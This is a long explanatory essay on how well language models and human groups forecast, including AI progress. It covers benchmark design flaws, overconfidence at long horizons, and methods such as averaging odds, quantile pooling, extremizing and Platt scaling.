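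Some superforecasters had noticed that the benchmark's design favoured an early win for AI, according to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. They pointed to the data-heavy questions and to the human scores, which date from a single round in 2024. They seem to have given these points too little weight, or expected AI's progress to slow down.

### Borrowed prices, easy questions and leaked answers

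ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites this result to argue that AI systems may be copying the market. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated even if it cannot judge how uncertain the question is.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much the market price contributes to forecast accuracy, using ForecastBench results on market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, adjusted for question difficulty, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

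| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

On their own, the baseline models did barely better than a coin toss, and when they had the market price, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came close. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison between humans and AI is fair in that respect, but neither score measures forecasting skill without a market to consult.

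The two groups are also hard to compare because they answered different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, all from July 2024, while some AI systems have answered about 3,000. ForecastBench corrects for difficulty by subtracting the market's own error on each question. Dominus found this correction imperfect because forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where its forecast is uncertain, but the effect on the superforecasters' score was only 0.0006 Brier points.

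Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which makes overconfidence harder to see. Suppose a model shows no overconfidence on these near-certain questions, but is 80% confident on the other half and gets only 50% of them right. Its average overconfidence across the whole set is 15 points, but someone who used it only on the hard questions would find 30.

In backtests, leaked answers can hide a model's overconfidence as well as improve its score. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers and gets 60% of them right. On a quarter of the questions, a search result published after the event then leads it to the correct answer without changing its stated confidence. It gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, for a total of 70%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the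 answers when the systems submit their forecasts.

Good Judgment would prefer tests in which superforecasters can discuss questions and update their answers. Its example is the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision in September 2025. Superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low nineties and an AI system's was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut the rate, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement. A forecast of 100% can never turn out to be too cautious, and being certain instead of 92% sure improved their Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

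Published studies of calibration have reached different results. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that a test by Lukas Nel found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most scored worse than they would have by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven models for the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win a day before each football match, and found no consistent bias. However, it tested the average of the seven models' probabilities. Averaging pulls forecasts away from the extremes, so each model could have been overconfident even though the average was not.

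The football study provides better evidence that models can tell which questions are hard. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result they favoured occurred 49.8% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest ratings and 73.1% in the group with the highest. A user could have used these ratings before kick-off to tell which forecasts to trust less. Football may be an unusually favourable test case, since every match has team records and bookmakers' odds, and researchers can use a whole fixture list instead of choosing the interesting games.

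### Long horizons and runaway growth

Most of the live tests cover a few weeks or months. To study longer horizons without waiting, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave models a report on the state of the world, and asked about turns 90 to 270. They then continued the games to get the answers. Models answered almost every question about turn 60 correctly, which shows they could read the reports.

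On yes-or-no questions, nine selected models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at turn 90, 0.287 at turn 210 and 0.264 at turn 270. Average scores above 0.25 are strong evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to average 0.25 or less. At turn 210 the squared calibration error must therefore have averaged at least 0.037, which means a typical gap of at least 19 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. Luck could account for some of this, because the questions came from only eleven game worlds.

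Models also gave ranges for quantities such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Large drops were predictable, since the treasury ended up more than 40% below its peak in 91% of the games.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used the same game to test whether more capable models give better ranges. It ranked 28 models by their results on standard AI benchmarks and correlated this ranking with forecast accuracy. More capable models tended to be more accurate at turn 90 (correlation +0.67) but less accurate at turn 270 (−0.42). Their 10th percentiles were about as good as those of weaker models, but their 90th percentiles were much too high because they extrapolated rapid growth that a war or a collapse later ended.

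To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public health measure reverses them. The more capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When linear growth ended in the same kind of drop, they did better (+0.61). The problem therefore seems to occur only when growth accelerates and then reverses. It also appeared in real data on Covid-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza, which grows less explosively.

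The Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation cases are weak evidence of how often models fail in this way, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that growth had reversed. A forecaster who correctly gave booms a 70% chance of continuing would look too bullish if judged only on booms that ended. The measles data are better because they cover all 1,339 usable state outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. In those data, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks. The 95% interval at twenty weeks is −0.69 to −0.03, so the true effect could be small.

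Telling a model what the numbers represent sometimes helps. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a Covid-19 series, the more capable models became the better forecasters. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

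### Why one threshold can hide the problem

On yes-or-no questions from the same games, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. They also did better when Merrill and colleagues turned the models' ranges into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, so the result isn't due to ranges being harder to write than single probabilities.

Suppose a treasury holds 100 coins, and two models both give it a 70% chance of holding more than 100 later. The first model puts the 90th percentile at 300 coins and the second puts it at 3,000. The treasury then falls to 80. Both models get a Brier score of 0.49 on whether it would exceed 100. But under a score for the 90th percentile, the penalty for a forecast that was too high is a tenth of the error, so the first model loses 22 points and the second loses 292.

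The continuous ranked probability score penalizes bad upper estimates because it evaluates the forecast at every threshold, including whether the treasury would exceed 500, 1,000 or 2,000. ForecastBench has scored only yes-or-no questions, so a model could rank first on it while giving terrible upper estimates. Anyone who judges a forecaster by a single question, such as whether AI revenue will pass $100 billion, could miss the same problem.

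The bold model would have scored better, however, if the treasury had grown to 2,000 coins. It would have lost only 100 points, while the cautious model would have lost 1,530, nine-tenths of the number of coins by which its forecast was too low. Which model is better in the long run depends on how often fast growth continues. Scoring in coins also makes the penalty for overshooting especially large, because a forecast that is ten times too high misses by far more coins than one that is ten times too low.

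The more capable models gave wider ranges, raising the top and leaving the bottom where it was, so it would also be misleading to call this failure overprecision. Widening the ranges further in both directions would have made the 90th percentile even worse. Correcting the forecasts would have required moving probability from continued growth to collapse.

AI company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete have both grown at an accelerating rate. This growth has mostly continued so far, and human forecasters have underestimated it. A model that extended the trend would have been more accurate than they were, but it would also make the largest errors if a shortage of chips, money or electricity stopped the growth.

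### Forecasts of AI by AI

Language models have a much more limited track record on AI progress itself. Alexander includes AI systems among the top forecasters who gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026, but a single question can't establish how well calibrated those systems are.

The Metaculus spring tournament included questions about AI, but some were about companies more than technology, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The analysis reports scores by question type, not by subject. Even a breakdown by subject would provide little evidence, because the 297 questions covered 17 subjects, or about 17 questions each if spread evenly, and detecting a 15-point gap in calibration requires about 70.

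Researchers can't easily use backtests to evaluate language models' forecasts of AI progress, because a model's own abilities can reveal the outcome. Suppose someone asks a 2026 model to imagine that it is 2022 and to forecast whether AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even if the model has never read about the result, it can solve Olympiad problems, which reveals the answer.

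AI systems may also inherit the human tendency to expect slow progress. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a program trained on human forecasts from prediction platforms to adjust a model's probabilities. It warns that the training data may reflect those platforms' emphasis on politics and economics. The program could also learn the forecasters' errors. If people give 5% to AI milestones that happen 20% of the time, a program trained to match them will also give 5%, and its training will not penalize the error.

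Training on outcomes instead of human forecasts should help, but perhaps not by much. Suppose one training question in twenty is about AI, and events people rate at 5% happen 20% of the time on AI questions and 5% of the time on others. Across all the questions, these events happen 5.75% of the time, so a model that learns one general rule will move its forecast from 5% to about 6%. To do better, it has to learn that people underestimate these events on AI questions, and it has few independent AI developments to learn that from.

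Instructions can push a model's forecasts in the same direction. Metaculus tells its bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is reasonable advice for a general tournament, and about two-thirds of the spring yes-or-no questions resolved no. But the superforecasters of 2022 already gave too much weight to the status quo when they forecast AI.

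Agreement between bots would be weak evidence against a shared error, because many of them use the same models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed outside bot makers who replied had all used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and nine had used GPT-5.4.

Many forecasts of AI risk are conditional, which raises a further difficulty. For example, the expert panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe if progress is rapid. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

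It is therefore unclear whether a good AI forecaster would expect too little or too much AI progress. Human forecasts and advice to favour the status quo would make it expect too little, while a habit of extending fast growth could make it expect too much. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026 that ask for several percentiles instead of one probability. If some cover AI benchmarks one, two and three years ahead, the first answers will arrive within a year and show errors at both ends of the range.

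## Combining forecasts: when to add certainty and when to remove it

Researchers, superforecasters, prediction markets and language models usually give different forecasts of how fast AI will progress. The rule used to combine these forecasts can greatly change how confident the result looks. Some widely used rules are designed to make the combined forecast more certain than the average of the individual ones. This often improves forecasts on general questions, but on AI it could amplify a mistake that most forecasters share.

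### Pooling probabilities

The two simplest ways to combine forecasts are to take the mean or the median of the probabilities. A third is to take the geometric mean of the odds. To do this, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, or log odds.

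The rules can give very different results for rare events. In the 2023 debate on AI risk, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.25 and 0.0012) is 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%. The table also shows what happens when a third forecaster joins either side.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
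|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.12% | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20%, 20%, 0.12% | 13% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 20%, 0.12%, 0.12% | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0.7% |

In an evenly split group, a single person can move the median from one camp's answer to the other's.

The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the two groups is correct but has no idea which. They see a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, which makes 10% overall. To reach 1.7% by the same reasoning, they would have to give the concerned group only an 8% chance of being correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, so a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 5% would be justified using the mean but not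 using the geometric mean of odds.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when all the forecasters have weighed the same considerations and differ mostly because of random error. Errors in small probabilities tend to be multiplicative (someone who means 1% might say 0.5% or 2%), and the geometric mean treats those two errors as nearly equal in size.

The choice between mean and median matters more when the crowd is less skilled. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on an LLM forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, compared the two on 498 ForecastBench questions using Brier scores, where lower is better. For members of the public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112.

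### Pooling ranges and dates

One can combine forecasts of when a milestone will arrive by picking a year and averaging the probabilities that forecasters give for arrival by then, or by picking a probability and averaging the years in which each forecaster's estimate reaches it. The second method, called averaging quantiles, gives a narrower combined range.

Suppose two forecasters predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence with normal distributions that have a standard deviation of five years, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2065. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution of the same width centred on 2050. Its 80% range is 2044 to 2056, although each forecaster gave those years only about a 4% chance. Averaging their probabilities instead preserves their disagreement, giving a distribution with one hump around each forecaster's date and an 80% range from 2031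 to 2069.

Averaging quantiles can still work well. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) used economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, and found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities, whether the average of the probabilities was overconfident or underconfident. It also shows that the two methods always give the same mean, but the average of the quantiles always has a lower variance.

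Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, used 49 studies of expert judgement to test whether the true values fell in pooled ranges about as often as they should have. At the 5% significance level, ranges made by averaging the experts' quantiles failed in 28 studies, and ranges made by averaging their probabilities failed in two. Perfectly calibrated ranges would fail in two or three by chance.

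These results can both be true, because a narrow forecast can score well overall by being close to the truth most of the time and still fail a test of calibration. Economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter and soon learn how accurate they were, but forecasters of AI milestones don't get that feedback and often disagree by decades. Cooke's result is therefore probably the better guide for AI forecasters.

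A third option is to take the median probability for each year, as Adamczewski did with the AI Impacts surveys. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this produces narrower ranges and better calibration than the mean if the experts are independent and well calibrated, but neither condition clearly holds for AI researchers.

### Why agreement can justify more certainty

Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters start from even odds, look at entirely separate evidence and both arrive at 80%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 4, so the combined evidence multiplies them by 16, which gives a probability of 94%. When they both say 80%, the event will happen 94% of the time, so their average of 80% is underconfident even though each forecaster is well calibrated.

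Extremizing corrects this by moving the pooled probability p away from 50%:

new probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The formula converts p to odds, raises the odds to the power a and converts the result back to a probability. With a = 2, a forecast of 80% has odds of 4, which become 16, or 94%, the right answer for the two forecasters. With a = 1, nothing changes. With a = 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 2, or 67%. A forecast of 50% stays at 50% for any value of a.

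*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues for extremizing combined forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. First, each forecaster knows that they have seen only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, but the group as a whole has seen more, so its combined forecast needs less hedging. Second, random errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% mostly push them towards the middle. This affects the mean but not the median, so a median needs less extremizing.

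For larger groups, the right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Let L₀ be the log odds before anyone looked at any evidence, and let L be the average of the forecasters' log odds afterwards. If n forecasters each have entirely separate evidence, the combined log odds are

L₀ + n(L − L₀).

Suppose n forecasters start from the same prior log-odds, L₀, and their average moves to L after each sees some evidence. If their evidence is independent, the combined forecast should move n times as far from L₀ as the average did. If they all have the same evidence, it should move only to L. A hundred forecasters with independent evidence would justify multiplying the average's movement by a = 100, but that is far too large for any real group, because people read the same news.

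Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that is safe to use when nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. In their setup, a forecaster chooses a rule for combining forecasts, and then an adversary chooses what each expert knows to make the rule perform as badly as possible. The adversary's choice must satisfy one condition, which Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes as diminishing returns to learning what another expert knows. For large groups, the factor with the best worst-case performance is the square root of 3, about 1.73.

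The condition fails in an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, which Sevilla cites in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. A dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player holding it would have said 0%, so the third player is certain to win. Every ordinary pooling rule gives 50%, and extremizing does not change that.

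However, the factor has done well on real forecasts. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a single factor to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. Sevilla notes that 1.73 lies within their confidence interval, but warns that a factor chosen in hindsight may fit one set of questions too closely. His own test used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and gave recent forecasts more weight.

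| Pooling rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Same, moved away from 50% by the best-fitting factor (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Same, moved away from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 |
| Same, moved away from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the fitted one, which is reassuring because nobody had tuned it to these questions. Changing the starting point gave the best result.

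### Away from what?

The usual formula for extremizing moves forecasts away from 50%, but the argument for extremizing requires moving them away from the probability the forecasters started from. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast there is bold, because something has led the forecaster to think rain is four times as likely as usual.

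Suppose two forecasters start from a 10% chance of rain, and separate evidence leads each of them to 40%. The usual formula with a = 2 lowers the combined forecast to 31%, but it should rise because both have evidence for rain. Each forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 6, so together they multiply the odds by 36, which gives a forecast of 80%.

Sevilla used 36% as the starting point because that share of the questions in his test had resolved yes. He notes that this is slightly unfair, because the figure was known only after the questions resolved, though it had been fairly stable over time. Lichtendahl and colleagues also built a starting rate into their rules, and found that these rules combined statistical models' forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars more accurately than existing methods did.

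AI forecasts often have no agreed starting point. Applying the usual formula with a = 1.73 to the pooled 1.7% risk of catastrophe gives 0.09%, which is lower than even the sceptics' figure. The formula starts from 50%, so it counts the concerned group's 20% as evidence of safety, whereas someone who started from 1% would count it as evidence of danger. Scores on ordinary questions can't settle which starting point is right, because if no catastrophe happens, the Brier scores for 1.7% and 0.09% differ by only 0.0003.

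### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

When forecasters have seen some of the same evidence, the average counts it more than once, and making the combined forecast less extreme can be right. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each has seen the outcomes of two earlier loans, including one that both saw. The person combining their forecasts has seen none. Each expert's estimate is the number of defaults they saw plus one, divided by the number of loans they saw plus two.

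The first expert saw two defaults and forecasts 3/4, or 75%. The second saw one default and one repayment, and forecasts 2/4, or 50%. The loan they both saw must have defaulted, since the first expert saw only defaults. Together they saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the correct forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%, which is slightly too far from the starting point of 50% because it counts the shared default twice.

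Extremizing is sometimes right even when the evidence overlaps. If both experts had said 75%, they would have seen three defaults in three loans between them, and the correct forecast would be 80%. If they had seen four separate loans, it would be 83%. Overlap weakens the case for extremizing and sometimes reverses it, but the reversal is small in these examples.

Neyman suspects that forecasts should be extremized less when they are close together, because the forecasters probably have more information in common. But a wide spread doesn't prove that the forecasters have separate evidence. The two groups in the AI risk debate spent eight weeks on the same arguments and still disagreed by a factor of 200.

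The argument for setting *a* well below 1 depends on forecasters sharing the same mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues assume that each expert is calibrated, and say that forecasts from anyone who isn't should be recalibrated before pooling. If every forecaster says 90% for events that happen 75% of the time, the stated odds are 9 and the correct odds are 3, so *a* = 0.5 corrects the forecasts. Adding more forecasters who are overconfident in the same way will not help. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues separated the ways pooling improved geopolitical forecasts, and found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing random noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias.

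### What one surprise can show

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold, or odds of 0.094. Extremizing the forecast by squaring the odds (a = 2) would have lowered it to 0.9%, and shrinking it by taking their square root (a = 0.5) would have raised it to 23%. AI did win gold, so shrinking would have improved the Brier score from 0.84 to 0.59, and extremizing would have worsened it to 0.98.

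One example can't determine the right value of a, because the answer depends on which example is chosen. If an event was forecast at below 50% and then happened, a lower a always looks better. For a forecast of 8.6%, a = 0 would have given 50%, and a = −1, which swaps the probabilities that the event will and won't happen, would have given 91%. If an event forecast at 8.6% didn't happen, the best value of a is infinitely large.

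Choosing a value for *a* properly requires many forecasts near 8.6%, including those on uninteresting questions. By the Brier score, *a* = 0.5 improves on the original forecasts if more than about 16% of the events happen, and *a* = 2 improves on them if fewer than about 5% happen. Between those rates, the original forecasts score better than either adjustment. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 16% takes about 40 independent questions.

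The experts' starting point matters here too, but nobody recorded it. If they had begun by thinking that such a result had a 2% chance, and each had found separate reasons to raise it to 8.6%, extremizing from 2% with a = 2 would have produced a forecast of 30%. The error might then have been not extremizing upward enough.

### Recalibration from past forecasts

A forecaster with a long record can fit the correction to that record. The simplest way is to draw a recalibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the probability that the forecaster gave them. If events given 90% happened 80% of the time, the forecaster's next 90% becomes 80%. With few forecasts at each probability the curve will be jagged, so researchers usually fit a smooth rule. The most common is Platt scaling:

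new log odds = a × (old log odds) + b.

If b is zero, Platt scaling is the same as the extremizing formula, as Alur and colleagues show. A nonzero b shifts every forecast in the same direction, towards yes or towards no, so Platt scaling can correct a directional bias as well as too much or too little certainty.

Suppose that AI milestones given 5% happen 20% of the time and those given 80% happen 95% of the time. The forecasters expect too little progress in both cases, and multiplying all their odds by 4.75 corrects both errors exactly. Someone who had checked only the 5% forecasts might conclude that the forecasters were overconfident and shrink everything towards 50%. With a = 0.47, this would also turn 5% into 20%, but it would lower 80% to 66% instead of raising it to 95%. An analyst can't tell which correction is right from a record that consists mostly of surprising successes.

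Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on their system, which averaged ten separate forecasts for each question. Without correction, the system's Brier score was 0.1140. They fitted each correction twice, once to the benchmark (leaving out the question being scored) and once to an older set of questions.

| Correction | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to older questions |
|---|---|---|
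| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression (any curve that never falls) | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

All three corrections helped, but Platt scaling kept only about half of its benefit when it was fitted to older questions. Isotonic regression, the most flexible of the three, kept almost none. Setting a to 1.73 without any fitting scored 0.1076, which beat every correction fitted to the older questions. If a correction loses this much benefit between two sets of general questions, one fitted to general questions may lose more on questions about AI.

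One partial solution is to let the correction vary by type of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that uses one value of a for all of ForecastBench but adjusts b separately for each of the benchmark's nine question sources. A penalty keeps these adjustments small unless the data strongly support them. The same method could give AI questions a separate adjustment, but with so few independent AI outcomes the penalty would keep it close to zero. According to the paper, its historical results may be optimistic because the data used to fit the correction still included forecasts of the same question on other dates.

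### Why language models' forecasts may need opposite corrections

Alur and colleagues moved their system's forecasts towards 0% or 100% because they found that language models hedge too much. They say that models often give 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and suggest that training on human feedback causes this. In one example, the model had to forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later, which he did. It calculated a better than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, considered an approaching competition in Paris, and then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. With a = 1.73, Alur and colleagues' adjustment raises 97% to 99.8%.

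In hindsight, the best value of a was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median on the same benchmark. Both were therefore underconfident, contrary to a general claim of overconfidence.

A later test gave a different result. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the same laboratory, applied the same factor of 1.73 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 questions from summer 2026, this made the Brier score 1.7% worse. Averaging ten runs of the model improved the score by 6.6%.

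Random noise could explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues also asked the model for the probability that each event would not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs cut this to about 11 points. Forecasts with this much noise are often too extreme by accident, and extremizing makes them worse. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but the model says 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Its average squared error relative to 70% is 0.01. Extremizing with a = 1.73 changes the two answers to 67% and 92% and raises the error to 0.024.

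It is therefore safer to average first and extremize afterwards, as Alur and colleagues did. But noise may not be the whole explanation, because the two tests also used different models and questions, and GPT-5.1 was told that its score would penalize overconfidence.

Yuan and colleagues also tried shrinking the forecasts. Moving each forecast towards the average for a small group of related questions improved the score by 0.9%, and moving every forecast towards zero improved it by 1.2%. Neither result is good evidence that the model was overconfident in general. Moving a 10% forecast to 9% makes it more extreme, so the second result suggests that the model slightly overestimated how often things would happen.

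### Overconfident people, underconfident crowds

Most of the fitted corrections make pooled forecasts more extreme, but this doesn't show that the individual forecasters were underconfident. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that supports 70%. Both overconfidently say 75%. Together, their evidence supports 84%, so the average of 75% is 9 points too low, even though each forecaster was 5 points too high. This may partly explain why individual PredictionBook users were overconfident while the Metaculus community median was underconfident, although the two sites also ask different questions.

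People's overconfidence on hard questions therefore doesn't imply that one should shrink a crowd's forecast of AI progress. The success of extremizing on Metaculus and ForecastBench isn't enough reason to extremize it either, because a single factor fitted to thousands of questions mostly reflects the ordinary ones, and the right factor may vary with difficulty. AI forecasters also share much of their evidence, which weakens the main argument for extremizing. Correcting their shared tendency to expect slow progress requires changing b more than a.

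Anyone who combines published forecasts also needs to check whether they have already been extremized. Metaculus extremizes one version of its community forecast, and Alur and colleagues' system extremizes its own output. Applying a factor of 1.73 to a forecast that already includes it gives a total factor of about 3, which would turn an original crowd forecast of 80% into 98.5%.

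## Correcting confidence by how hard the question is

Someone who combines forecasts has to decide how far to trust them before anyone knows the answers, so it would help a great deal to know which questions are hard. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) sorted questions into quarters by how many days a simple vote of the crowd had favoured the wrong answer. On the hardest quarter, a weighted vote was right 29% of the time, while a neural network that also read the forecasters' written reasons was right 64% of the time. On the other three quarters, the weighted vote did better. It would be best to use the network only on the hardest quarter, but nobody can calculate this measure of difficulty while a question is open.

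An aggregator therefore needs signs of difficulty that are visible when the forecasts are made. These signs indicate how large the errors are likely to be, but not whether the forecasters have already allowed for them. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict. Yet *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, found that Kalshi's sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before a market closed, so traders had largely allowed for the difficulty.

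The question of whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may be hard for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten suggests that chance plays almost no part in it, and that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know nearly the whole answer. Overconfidence is probably more likely on such questions than on those decided by chance, because people have no way to count what they have failed to understand, as they can with past upsets.

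### Signs of difficulty that are visible in advance

**Horizon.** *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that language models and markets both became more accurate as the answer approached. But less accurate forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident. Le calculated the extremizing factor that would make prices match the outcomes, so a factor above 1 means that they were underconfident. On Kalshi the average factor rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead, so distant prices were too cautious. The expert panel's FrontierMath ranges had the opposite fault, and were much too narrow at the longer horizon. A long horizon is a reason to check confidence, but not to lower it automatically. (Le's data cover less than five years, so they reveal little about forecasts for 2050.)

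Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested disagreement as a sign of difficulty on seven AI advisors, all built on Google's Gemini models, that forecast three-month returns on 232 shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points on the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.1 on the quarter with the most. Predicting no change at all would have given almost the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2. The advisors disagreed most about assets whose prices were about to move a lot. Their disagreement is therefore useful for deciding how wide a forecast range should be, but their lower error when they agreed doesn't show that they had more skill.

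The assets' past volatility was at least as good a sign of difficulty as disagreement. The quarter of questions with the least volatile price histories had an average error of 8.0 points, although volatility's advantage over disagreement disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first of the four batches of forecasts. A comparable sign for AI would be how much a benchmark's top score has jumped in the past.

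Agreement can also be misleading. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters with old information as all drifting towards the same long-run average, so they disagree less even as each becomes less able to predict the outcome. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty by how evenly the average forecast spreads probability across the possible answers, from 0 for certainty to 1 when every answer is equally likely. This measure can be calculated before the outcome is known, but it can't detect a shared mistake. For example, the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold scores 0.16, close to the easy end.

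Disagreement is most useful for setting the width of a range. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the panel's forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A typical expert's own range reflects only the individual uncertainty. Since width grows with the square root of variance, the pooled range should be about 1.4 times as wide as the expert's (1/√0.49). In the published forecasts of the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert's 50% range was 9% to 28%, and the pooled range was 7.3% to 34.6%, which is 1.4 times as wide. Anyone who starts from one panellist's range has reason to widen it by about 40% before looking at any track record.

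The experts gave wider ranges for later years, but their disagreement grew faster. Between their forecasts for 2025 and 2030 on the same question, the standard deviation due to each expert's own uncertainty rose about 3.5-fold, while the standard deviation due to disagreement rose about 4.5-fold.

**No comparable past cases.** *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that AI forecasters may not be considering the right explanation at all, as when many observers failed to foresee the rise of language models. The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics shows how this can hurt forecasts. Chen and colleagues compared advance forecasts from nine AI systems and a prediction market, and none scored better than a forecast that named nobody would have. The language model Fable 5.1 scored best, and it left 71% of its probability for people it had not named. The other systems with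 published figures left between 31% and 41%. One prize is weak evidence, but the committee deliberates in secret and often picks outsiders, so forecasters had good reason beforehand to give unlisted names a large share of the probability.

An aggregator can measure how unstable forecasts are by asking people the same question twice. If no important news arrives in between and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, about 30% of the variation between people is noise. Pulling each answer 30% of the way towards the group's average then removes the expected effect of that noise. Periods without news are hard to find in AI, but the expert panel's large revisions in opposite directions suggest that the noise is substantial.

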